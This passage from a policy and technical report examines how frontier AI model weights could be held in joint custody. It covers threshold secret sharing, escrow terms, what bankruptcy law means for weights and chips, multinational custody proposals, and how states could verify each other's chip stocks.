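- Several parties must approve each use. This gives them the most control but is the hardest to build, because the model must be technically unable to run without their approval.

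At least one government facility already has a copy of a developer's weights. *Classified frontier*, a 2026 blog post, describes how people carried the weights of OpenAI's o3 by hand to Venado, a supercomputer on a classified American network with no outside connection. The post calls o3 the company's leading reasoning model at the time. The transfer added a second complete copy of the weights and did not divide control of the model.

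### How threshold sharing works

Threshold sharing splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can recover it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution needs only one number per person. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. In this two-of-three example, all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

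1. The secret key is 7. The person who creates the shares, called the dealer, picks a random slope, 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x.
2. The dealer calculates the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 12, 17 and 22, which leave remainders of 1, 6 and 0. Each holder gets one of these as a share.
3. Holders 1 and 2 combine their shares. The line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. One step back, at x = 0, its height is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

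Any other pair of holders can do the same. But holder 1 alone knows only that the line has height 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 3, a slope of 9 would fit, because 3 + 9 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help holder 1 narrow them down.

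For a higher threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. A real key is a number of 256 bits or so, and each share is about the same length. Splitting the weights this way would give every holder a 2-terabyte share, so encrypting the weights and splitting the key is more practical.

Holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by switching to a new random curve that passes through the same secret. Old and new shares don't work together, so a thief who steals one share before the replacement and another after it can't combine them. Shamir also shows how to give some people more control by giving them more shares, for example three to a company's president, two to each vice-president and one to each other executive.

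Threshold sharing does not protect against the dealer, who has seen the whole key. The custodians can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever sees all of it. However, the developer had the weights before they were encrypted and may have kept another copy, so threshold sharing can't bind the developer unless the custodians can check that it kept none.

### Who can unlock and who can block

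When k of n shares are needed, any k holders can unlock the weights, and any n − k + 1 can block access by refusing, because fewer than k shares remain. If k is raised by one, a thief must obtain one more share, but one fewer holder is needed to block legitimate use. Shamir suggests setting n at 2k − 1, as in a three-of-five scheme. The key can then be recovered after the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key.

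Suppose one of five custodians goes bankrupt and its share passes to a liquidator. A government threatens a second, and a third doesn't answer, perhaps because the only employee with access has left. The other two want to unlock the weights for a legitimate reason, such as restoring a hospital's service.

| Shares needed | Holders needed to block | Can the two sound holders unlock the weights? | Can the government unlock them if it gets all three troubled shares? |
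|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes, and any two would do |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Only with one of the other three | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Only with two of the other three | No |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Only with all of the other three | No |

In the three-of-five scheme, the two sound holders can unlock the weights if the bankrupt holder's liquidator provides a third share. If the liquidator refuses, they need the coerced holder's share, so the government can keep the hospital from getting its service back. If the government also buys the bankrupt holder's share and finds the absent holder's, it has three shares and can unlock the weights itself.

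The custodians should issue new shares as soon as one of them fails, while at least three can still cooperate. The old shares can still unlock the weights until at least three of the five are destroyed. If no state has power over more than two of the five custodians, no state can unlock the weights or block access to them by coercing only the custodians within its reach.

Threshold custody of keys already works elsewhere. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has seven people who can help recover the root key that secures the domain name system. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* explains that any five are enough, so the key can survive the loss of two holders, but three could block its recovery. ICANN needs these people only if a disaster destroys its normal facilities. A model's custodians would have to act much more often, at least every time a server restarted.

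### The weights are whole while the model runs

Threshold sharing protects a key only while the shares are apart. In Shamir's example of a company that signs checks, a device combines three executives' shares into a temporary copy of the signing key, signs with it and destroys it. Between uses the device contains no secret, so it doesn't need protection against inspection. But someone who altered the device before the shares were combined could make it keep the key.

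The exposure lasts longer with a model, because the decrypted weights stay in the server's memory for as long as the server runs it, possibly for months. Someone who copied the weights from memory would never need the custodians again. Custodians can decrypt the weights together without ever assembling the key, but this still leaves a complete set of weights on one machine.

Tamper-resistant hardware is the cheaper remedy. Each custodian checks the server's attestation before sending an encrypted share that only the approved program can read. The program combines the shares and loads the weights as in ordinary confidential computing. It can also be written to stop after a day unless enough custodians approve again, which comes close to joint approval of each use.

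The custodians then have to trust the hardware and the program instead of the server's owner. The TEE.fail attack showed that an owner who can open today's servers can break the hardware's protection. The proposed secure weight module would be harder to open. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware-enforced custody could also help states verify agreements.

### Computing on split weights

The other remedy is never to bring the weights together. In secure multiparty computation, each custodian does arithmetic on its own shares, and the custodians combine only the final result. For instance, if the three holders in the earlier example each double their share, 1, 6 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 can then recover twice the secret, which is 14, or 3 modulo 11, without anyone reassembling the original 7.

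Adding secrets is just as easy, but multiplying two secrets requires the holders to exchange messages. A language model needs such multiplications throughout, because the numbers passed between layers depend on the secret weights and must stay secret too.

In homomorphic encryption, one machine computes on encrypted weights, and the custodians share the key needed to decrypt the answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) presents both methods as ways to prevent anyone from using or training a model without every party's agreement. This could help state-backed institutes from different countries, or investors who jointly fund a model but have different requirements for its training.

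Both methods greatly increase the computing required. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the increase at more than 24-fold for multiparty computation and more than 1,000-fold for homomorphic encryption. Multiparty computation also required the parties to exchange more than 16 bytes per multiplication. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for each token would generate at least 16 terabytes of traffic per token, though protocols that handle a whole matrix in one step need much less.

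Those figures are eight years old, and the methods have improved. In 2023 a multiparty system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. This was an achievement for the field, but it is far too slow for a chatbot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that homomorphic encryption is also still too slow for AI models.

| Method | Cost in speed | What could expose the weights |
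|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | About 1–3% for tuned models on recent chips, 15–17% in tests on an older one | Tampering with the server |
| Secure weight module | Target of under 10%, but none exists | Defeating the enclosure |
| Splitting the model by layers | Little extra computing, but a network round trip for every token | Retraining the missing layers, or collusion |
| Multiparty computation | More than 24-fold in 2018 | Collusion among custodians |
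| Homomorphic encryption | More than 1,000-fold in 2018 | Collusion among key holders, or a broken cipher |

Martic and colleagues proposed splitting the model by layers as a compromise. One party holds the first layer and another holds the rest. To use the model, the first party runs its layer and sends the resulting numbers to the second, which completes the calculation. During training, the second party also sends corrections back. Neither party can use the model alone, but each holds readable weights and could try to retrain the part it lacks.

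Martic and colleagues tested how hard it would be for an attacker with only part of a model to complete it by training. They took trained image classifiers and game-playing systems, replaced part of each with random numbers, and measured how much training was needed to restore the original performance, as a fraction of the original training. The number of missing parameters mattered less than the kind of layer that was missing and its position in the model. Game-playing systems were harder to complete because the attacker lacked the experience that the trained system would have generated.

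Residual networks, where each block adds its result to its input, were easier to complete than the other image classifiers. This is a bad sign for today's language models, which also have residual connections. The researchers tried only a few retraining methods and warn that much faster ones probably exist. But they gave the attacker all the training data, which a real custodian might not have. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on a large language model before a developer could rely on this kind of split.

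Distance is a smaller problem. If the two parties are 1,000 km apart, a round trip through optical fiber takes at least 10 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 100 tokens per second in one answer. A tight limit on outbound data is harder to meet. If the first party sends 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second allows about three tokens per second for all users together. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans network links between weight enclaves, which would also rule out splitting a model between enclaves in two countries.

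*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) has the related goal of letting anyone download a model and run it locally, but only with cryptographic authorization from its owner. In one approach, the owner keeps a small but essential part of the computation. Several custodians could hold that part jointly, although the person running the rest might again try to retrain the missing part.

### Terms of an escrow agreement

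Escrow is routine for ordinary software. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an escrow agent. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the agent releases the code to the bank, which can hire someone else to maintain it. An escrow agreement for model weights could have the same structure, but several terms would need to differ.

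The deposit has to include everything needed to run the model: the encrypted weights, a description of the architecture, the serving software, the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and the filters that block dangerous requests. If the customer also wants to continue training the model, the developer must add the temporary data that the training software keeps, which can be several times as large as the weights. The agent should not also hold the key, because it would then have a complete extra copy of the model and need security as good as the developer's, which a firm used to storing source code is unlikely to have.

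Testing is essential because a useless deposit would otherwise go unnoticed until someone needed it. Software escrow agents offer tests ranging from checking that the files open to building the full program. For weights, the agent can easily compare a hash of the deposited file with the developer's. A match shows that the file is intact, but the developer could still have encrypted an old model or supplied the wrong key. A full test decrypts the weights, runs a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers with the live model's, allowing for small differences from rounding. Because a full test exposes the weights, it should take place on protected hardware and perhaps only once for each major version.

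Release events should be facts that an outsider can verify, such as a court order opening bankruptcy proceedings or 30 days without service. The parties could easily dispute a condition like "the developer no longer acts responsibly". The agreement must also specify what the customer receives. A software customer normally gets the code with permission to use it for maintenance, but a customer that received weights could leak them. It would be safer for an approved operator to run the model for the customer, so that a release restores the service without giving the customer the weights.

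When a software customer requests a release, the agent typically notifies the supplier and gives it a week or two to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until an arbitrator or a court decides. The same rule makes sense for weights, because a wrongful release can't be undone. But a long dispute could harm a hospital that relies on the model, so the agreement might let the approved operator continue existing services during the dispute. A government with power over the agent can order a release regardless of the contract, but if custodians in several countries share the key, one such order is not enough to release the weights.

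Software escrow deposits often go out of date because suppliers improve their programs and forget to deposit the new version. A developer that changed its model every month would make twelve deposits a year. At 2 terabytes each, they would need only 24 terabytes of storage, so most of the cost would be in testing them. The agreement should set a deadline for each deposit and a penalty for missing it. It should also require a separate key for each version, so that releasing one key does not unlock the other versions.

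Deletion is difficult to prove, since an agent can wipe one drive and keep another. If a key is split into n shares and any k of them can recover it, only n − k + 1 holders need to destroy their shares to make the key unrecoverable, or three in a three-of-five scheme. This works only if nobody has already reassembled the key and kept a copy. Shamir adds that a departing holder must make the share inaccessible even to himself.

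### Proposals for joint custody by states

In June 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign government that relied on either model lost access to it and had no say in the decision.

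OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has renewed his call for an international regime led by the United States, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026). Governments would cooperate on shared standards in return for shared access to the technology, and Altman has suggested the G7 as one possible starting point. Shared access is weaker than custody of the weights, because a government that can use a model only through an American company's service can still lose it overnight.

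The most detailed plan for joint custody is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model, so any four members could block decryption.

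The scheme is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, but it doesn't match the plan's voting rules. Releasing weights would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and therefore a veto, but the other eight members could decrypt the weights without it because they need only six shares. Shamir's idea of giving some people extra shares would solve this. If the United States held four shares and the others one each, with nine of the twelve needed, decryption would require the United States and at least five others.

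A more serious weakness is that half of the project's data centers would be on American soil. The plan's example of defection is the United States seizing the data centers after the project creates AGI. The model would probably be running there by then, with its weights decrypted. Forethought therefore adds kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. If each could use them alone, any one of the nine governments could shut down the project. A milder variant would let each member destroy only the chips it owns.

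Forethought's note itself lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power among its main concerns. Readers have objected that the United States could make most decisions alone with its 52 percent, so other countries would have little reason to join. One reader cited the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Both objections are reasonable, but the key-sharing rule partly answers the first, because even a voting majority cannot decrypt a stored model unless six founders cooperate.

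Other proposals say less about who would hold the weights:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes a project led by the United States and its allies. Users could reach the model through a central service, or the project could transfer it to licensed bodies in member states.
- Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want countries other than the United States and China to build frontier models together. They assume for illustration that members would license the models, but leave open whether a central body should run them instead or the partnership should release them openly.
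- Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single, highly secure international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI development.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", where an outside body holds the decryption key or several parties must jointly authorize its release.

Transferring the weights to licensed bodies would spread the benefits but weaken control, because any one of them could leak the model. If ten bodies each had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18 percent. Belfield likens part of his plan to President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank for nuclear material. The comparison is limited because withdrawing weights, unlike withdrawing uranium, creates another copy to guard. A single facility like MAGIC avoids the extra copies, but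 its host country could seize everything at once.

None of these proposals identifies a frontier model that several states already control jointly, although a confidential arrangement could exist. Custodian states would need evidence that no member had kept an extra copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that confining weights to a few sites requires extremely strong security, including against insiders, that another party can verify.

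## What happens to weights and chips when a developer fails

One purpose of escrow is to keep a model available if its developer goes bankrupt. But a bankrupt developer's creditors want to sell its weights, and the company may no longer be able to pay the people who guard them.

An American company that hopes to keep operating usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it reorganize its debts or sell its business under court supervision. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee closes the company and sells what it owns. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, found virtually no bankruptcy cases that offered guidance on AI. The best-known AI bankruptcy, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, mostly concerned alleged fraud. Predictions about a frontier developer therefore rely on the statute and on cases about other assets.

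### The first weeks

Filing for bankruptcy triggers the automatic stay under section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code. Creditors can no longer sue over debts from before the filing, repossess property or take control of anything in the bankruptcy estate, which is nearly everything the company owned when it filed. Unless the court allows it, a lender can't repossess the chips that secure its loan, and a cloud provider generally can't switch off machines over bills left unpaid before the filing.

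The stay doesn't cover bills the company incurs after filing for bankruptcy. An electricity supplier can cut off a Chapter 11 company that has not given it adequate assurance of payment within 30 days of filing. A company that leases its accelerators need not keep up its lease payments for the first 60 days, but after that it must pay on time or risk losing the machines.

A bankrupt developer also has to pay its security staff. If a lender has a claim on the developer's cash, the developer can't spend it without the lender's consent or the court's permission. Many bankrupt companies therefore take out a new loan, and the new lender usually insists on approving the budget. Such loans are expensive; the genetic-testing company 23andMe paid 14 percent interest on the one it took out in its 2025 bankruptcy, according to the court opinion approving its sale (*In re 23andMe Holding Co*, U.S. Bankruptcy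 Court for the Eastern District of Missouri).

Creditors do have a reason to pay for guards. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, another law firm's briefing, explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, and only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret. A developer that dismisses its security team could lose that protection and get a lower price for the weights. But "reasonable" measures can fall far short of what would stop an intelligence service, so creditors have little financial reason to pay for SL4 or SL5 security.

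In Chapter 11, the existing managers normally stay in charge and keep the decryption keys. If the court appoints a trustee, control of the keys passes to the trustee, typically a lawyer or accountant without a secure facility. If resignations leave only one approver, two-person approval can't work, and the managers may be tempted to suspend it.

Federal law requires a bankrupt company to follow state law while it operates, so California's SB 53 would presumably still apply to a bankrupt developer. But the 23andMe opinion cites an earlier decision holding that this duty does not cover a company that is liquidating, which is when its security is likely to be weakest.

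### What the developer owns and what it rents

| Asset | Usual owner | What the estate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the developer trained from scratch | Developer | Sell them |
| Weights fine-tuned from another company's model | Depends on the license | Perhaps sell them, with the licensor's consent |
| Training data | Often outside licensors | Little, if the license forbids transfer |
| Chips the developer bought | Developer, often with a lender's claim on them | Sell them and pay the lender first |
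| Leased chips and cloud machines | Leasing company or cloud provider | Keep paying, or give them up |

Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI company may depend on infrastructure it does not fully own or control. If a developer rents all its machines, its estate may consist mainly of encrypted files, the decryption key and some contracts.

A company can easily lose licenses in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law normally lets a company keep a useful contract even if the contract forbids transferring it, but courts have made an exception for non-exclusive patent and copyright licenses. According to Morgan Lewis, federal appeals courts disagree about when this exception applies. In the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, a bankrupt company can't keep such a license without the licensor's consent, even for its own use. The First and Fifth Circuits block the company from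 keeping the license only if it actually intends to transfer it.

The stricter rule applies in both California, where several leading developers are based, and Delaware, where many American companies incorporate. A developer whose principal assets are in Texas could file there and use the more lenient rule. The difference matters most to a startup built on someone else's model, because it could lose the license its product depends on. A frontier developer owns its main weights, but it might lose the right to use licensed data or patents.

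### Chips as collateral

Data center companies borrowed at least $200 billion in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*. Some of these loans use AI chips as collateral. Often a separate company buys the chips, borrows against them and rents out their computing power. The lender then has a claim on the chips and the rental contracts.

The cloud company CoreWeave popularized such loans. In 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia H100s and other assets. In 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion for equipment to serve a contract with OpenAI. That loan was due in five years, with an interest rate four percentage points above a benchmark. If a developer in OpenAI's position failed, it would stop paying rent, and the cloud company's lenders would have to rely on the chips for repayment.

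Chips lose value quickly, so they are poor long-term collateral. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of accelerators with an $800 million loan and repays $160 million a year, while the chips lose 35 percent of their remaining value each year. After two years it owes $480 million on chips worth about $420 million. A forced sale of tens of thousands of chips could push the price even lower.

During the stay, those chips would lose about $15 million in value each month. The lender can ask the court for "adequate protection", which often means monthly payments to cover the loss. The company would have to make these payments from the same limited cash it uses to pay the guards. If it can't, the court may let the lender take the chips.

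Before anyone collects the servers, the developer has to erase or remove their drives, which may hold weights. If it encrypted the drives properly, destroying the keys is enough. A developer that has already dismissed its technicians may need to give outsiders access to the machines to do this work.

A lender can't always resell the chips freely. Under the November 2026 export rule, moving advanced chips to a new owner within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule's duties apply to anyone who possesses the hardware, even if they had no part in exporting it. A lender that took over a foreign data center would therefore also be subject to the license requirement for supplying Chinese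 companies, which starts at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s.

### Why a bankruptcy trigger may fail

A customer that depends on a model might want an escrow agent to release the weights as soon as the developer files for bankruptcy, but such a clause may be unenforceable. Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally prevents the other party from ending or changing a continuing contract solely because the company is insolvent or has filed. Sections 541(c) and 363(l) override clauses that would take away the company's property for the same reason. Without these limits on "ipso facto clauses", suppliers and customers could strip a failing company of what it needs to recover.

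The automatic stay is also a practical obstacle, because an escrow agent that handed over the weights might be interfering with the estate's property. A cautious agent would wait for a court order. Baker Donelson recommends escrow of weights "triggered by insolvency events" but does not discuss whether a court would enforce the trigger.

Section 365(n) gives some customers a better option. If a bankrupt company rejects (stops performing) a contract that licenses its intellectual property, the customer can keep the license if it continues to pay royalties. The customer also keeps its rights under any "supplementary" agreement, which can include an escrow agreement. The company may not interfere with the customer's contractual right to obtain the licensed material from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

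These rights are limited to what existed immediately before the filing, so a right to the weights that arises only on bankruptcy is open to challenge. A careful contract would therefore:

- give the customer a license from the day of signing, even if the customer may use the weights only after a release
- state that the weights are trade secrets and that the escrow agreement is supplementary to the license
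- make release depend on a failure of service, whether or not the developer is bankrupt

Section 365(n) helps a hospital that has a license to run the weights on its own servers. It probably doesn't help a hospital that only sends prompts to the developer's service, because Baker Donelson doubts that access to a service counts as intellectual property. It also doesn't help a government that wants the weights for safety reasons but has no license.

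### Selling to the highest bidder

A bankrupt company has to seek the best return for its creditors, and section 363 lets it sell assets free of most earlier claims. The sale of 23andMe, which had genetic data from about 13 million customers, shows how much price matters in such cases. Bidding started at $52 million, and the drug maker Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit founded by 23andMe's former chief executive Anne Wojcicki, then won the final round with $305 million.

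More than 30 states initially objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. An independent ombudsman recommended that 23andMe obtain each customer's consent before transferring the data. The judge refused to require this, partly because it might have stopped the sale. He also declined to require the buyer, TTAM, to act in customers' best interests, because nobody would have had clear authority to interpret or enforce that duty. TTAM did agree to keep the existing privacy policy, add some protections and accept limits on reselling the data. An appeals court refused California's request to halt the sale, which closed in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*.

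The most useful part of the opinion for weights is the judge's ruling that bankruptcy does not excuse a seller from general laws on who may buy something, such as firearms or endangered species. A law restricting the sale of dangerous weights would therefore probably bind a bankrupt developer. Without such a law, a judge might be reluctant to invent restrictions, as the judge was in the 23andMe case. The bankruptcy code provides for an ombudsman to protect personal data, but has no equivalent for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

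A restriction on transferring weights could also fail to cover a change of ownership. Under 23andMe's fallback plan, the data would have stayed in the company, and TTAM would have become the company's owner. The judge concluded that the states' privacy laws would not have applied, because no data would have moved. A buyer could acquire a developer the same way without copying its weights anywhere.

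Weights differ from most property at auction because the estate can sell them more than once. If one bidder offers $300 million for exclusive ownership and five others would each pay $80 million for a copy, selling five copies raises $100 million more for creditors, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. The auction itself is also risky if bidders receive the file for testing, because there could be several of them. The first 23andMe auction had seven. A seller of weights should instead let bidders test the model by sending it prompts.

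Delay also lowers the price of the weights. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites American government evaluations in 2026 that put leading Chinese open-weight models six to eight months behind American ones. The 23andMe sale took more than three months from the bankruptcy filing to closing. A similar delay could use up half that lead, so creditors would press for a quick sale with little review.

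### Foreign buyers and export controls

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign takeover of an American business, including one in bankruptcy, and the president can block it. A review and investigation can take 90 days, so the bankruptcy estate may prefer a slightly lower bid from an American company. CFIUS has less power over a sale of assets that don't amount to a business. It could clearly review a foreign purchase of a developer's staff, contracts and weights, but it might not be able to review the purchase of only a copy of the weights.

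Export controls could fill that gap, but they no longer have a category for weights. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created one, called 4E091, for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes 4E091 as requiring a license for every destination. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury warned in 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, though some accounts treat the 2025 announcement as its end. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and removed 4E091.

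The government can still act against a single company. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic directed the company to get a license before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to either model. Such a letter could stop a bankrupt developer from selling its weights abroad, and the public notice of a bankruptcy sale would give officials time to send one.

Its legal basis is uncertain, though. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the department's claim of authority over a model as novel and reports that an Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the letter. Much of the dispute concerns online access, which the department had previously said was not an export. The government would probably have a stronger case against sending the weights file to a foreign buyer, which looks much more like an ordinary export. Export controls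 would still not stop an American buyer from acquiring the weights and protecting them badly.

### What the government arranged with USEC

The uranium enrichment company USEC is a better precedent for state custody. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, it was the only company that enriched uranium with American technology, which the United States needed for nuclear weapons. USEC stopped enriching in May 2013 and filed for Chapter 11 in March 2014, while still developing a new generation of centrifuges.

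As a condition of its support, the Department of Energy had already obtained an option to take over the rights to the centrifuge technology if USEC failed to commercialize it, ExchangeMonitor reported. A 2012 funding agreement, reproduced by Law Insider, also made further support conditional on USEC transferring ownership of certain equipment to the department. About two months after the filing, the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory took over management of the project. *As Oak Ridge Takes Over American Centrifuge, Lawmakers Question Funding* (Fletcher, 2014) reports that the department and the bankruptcy court approved a $118 million subcontract that kept USEC involved in monitoring the machines.

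USEC emerged from bankruptcy in September 2014 as Centrus Energy, which said it had met all its obligations to customers throughout (Centrus Energy, 2014). It replaced $530 million of debt and $114 million of preferred stock with $240 million of new debt and new common stock. Only the parent company had filed for bankruptcy, not the subsidiary that ran daily operations (World Nuclear News, *USEC Inc reorganization gets court approval*).

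The rescue of the centrifuges ended in 2015, when the department cut the project's funding by about 60 percent and shut down the 120 machines in Ohio, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. Department of Energy shuts down American Centrifuge Plant at Piketon* (2015).

A government could make a similar arrangement with a developer, for example by offering a loan or a large contract in return for an option on the developer's weights. It would need to do so well before any crisis, because it would have less bargaining power once creditors had a say. Weights would be much cheaper to store than centrifuges but harder to take over in one respect, because the government would also have to find every remaining copy.

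### Five possible ends for the weights

| Outcome | Who controls the weights | What creditors get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer | The price | The buyer may protect or use them badly |
| State custody | A government agency | Whatever the state agreed to pay | Funding can stop, and the state can use the model |
| Escrow | The agent, then an approved operator | Possibly royalties | A court may block the release |
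| Sealed storage | Holders of a split key | Nothing unless someone buys the weights later | Someone has to pay for years of guarding |
| Verified deletion | Nobody | Nothing unless someone pays for it | Other copies may exist |

Sale is the default because it is the only outcome that reliably pays creditors. Managers or a trustee could not delete valuable weights to protect the public, since creditors would object and the court would probably agree with them. Someone who wanted the weights deleted might have to outbid the other buyers. Deletion would be more realistic if the weights had little commercial value but were still dangerous. Even then, destroying the encryption keys would not prove that no employee had made a copy earlier.

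Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon weights that cost more to keep than they are worth. The weights then normally go back to the bankrupt company, which may have no staff left to protect them. In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about toxic waste, the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of state laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. That exception would apply to weights only if such a law covered them.

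Sealed storage suits a model that nobody should use yet but that researchers may later want to study. In November 2025 Anthropic made a related commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment would continue if Anthropic reorganized under Chapter 11 and survived, but it doesn't cover liquidation, when the weights would be most likely to be lost. It is also a public statement rather than a contract with a custodian, so a trustee could probably ignore it. Anthropic could extend the commitment by paying an outside custodian in advance.

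### Planning for failure

Other dangerous or essential industries have to plan for insolvency. The largest American banks must file plans for their own orderly failure, and owners of nuclear power plants must set aside money to dismantle them. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require AI developers to file or fund a wind-down plan. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories to protect unpublished weights until they securely delete or publish them, but a bankrupt signatory may have no money to protect them.

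A useful plan would list every copy of the weights, say who owns each group of chips, and name people who could take over the keys. It would also need money that lenders can't claim. If guarding the weights cost $2 million a month, six months of protection would require $12 million in a separate trust. The developer should fund the trust while it is healthy, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes reverse transfers that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed.

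## How states could verify each other's weights and chips

A regulator can order a failing developer to list its chips and every copy of its weights, and a court can punish it for leaving some out, but no court has that power over the United States or China. If the two agreed to limit how they train or use frontier models, each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying. Otherwise, a state that complied could fall behind one that cheated.

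### What the states would have to prove

An agreement might require both states to test large models before using them and to keep the weights in named data centers. Each state would then want evidence of four things:

- the chips the other state has declared exist and are where they should be
- the other state has no large stock of undeclared chips
- nobody has moved the weights or used them outside the agreed terms
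- the inspections haven't given away secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors confirm that a model came from the training the developer described and that it passes the required tests. To find undeclared work, they check whether known data centers did any work beyond what was declared, and they look for hidden data centers.

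A cheating state will break the rules wherever it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would detect a false training record 95 percent of the time but a hidden data center only 20 percent of the time, the state will build the hidden data center, and better checks on training records would not stop it.

The main methods fail in different ways, so states would need to combine several of them:

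| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that vanished after leaving the factory | Secret production | Records exist, but rivals can't see each other's |
| Register of serial numbers, with inspections | Declared chips that are missing | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Could start soon |
| Seals and cameras | Removal or tampering between visits | Misuse of chips left in place | In use for nuclear material |
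| Power monitoring | Large undeclared use at a known site | Small uses, hidden sites | Meters exist, but estimates of normal use need work |
| Taps on the links between chips | Work that doesn't fit the declaration | Work that never crosses a link | Needs development |
| Signed reports from chips | Which programs and weights a chip loads | Forgeries by an owner who breaks the chip | Features exist, but not secure enough against states |
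| Repeating samples of declared work | False records of training or use | Work left out of the records | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Possibly any violation | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Available now |

### Production records and serial numbers

The count can start at the factory, because very few companies make the most advanced accelerators. An inspecting state can estimate how many chips another country should have and compare the result with its declaration:

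expected stock = earlier stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed

Factories can hide chips by overstating their losses. A factory cuts its chips from discs of silicon called wafers, and some of the chips on each wafer don't work. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 chips on each, could report that 70 percent work when the true figure is 75 percent. It would have 30,000 working chips a month that appear in no record. Inspectors would have to watch the testing stage to notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections of chip factories, and possibly continuous monitoring.

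The United States can ask Nvidia for its sales records but has no comparable access to Chinese factories. Sales records also don't reliably show who holds the chips, because they would list the estimated 140,000 accelerators smuggled to China in 2024 under buyers who no longer have them.

A register would list each chip's serial number, owner, site and repairs. People can copy a printed number onto another chip, so inspectors should also have the chip sign a random challenge, as in a delay-based location check.

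States may refuse to hand over a full register because it would also be a list of military targets. They could instead commit to the list without revealing it. The declaring state adds a long random number to each entry and hands over only a hash of the result. When inspectors pick an entry, the state reveals it along with its random number, and the inspectors check that the hash matches. The state can't change the list after learning which entries they picked. But this would not conceal big data centers for long, because a random sample of a few hundred chips would almost certainly include some from any site that held 5 percent of the total.

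### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

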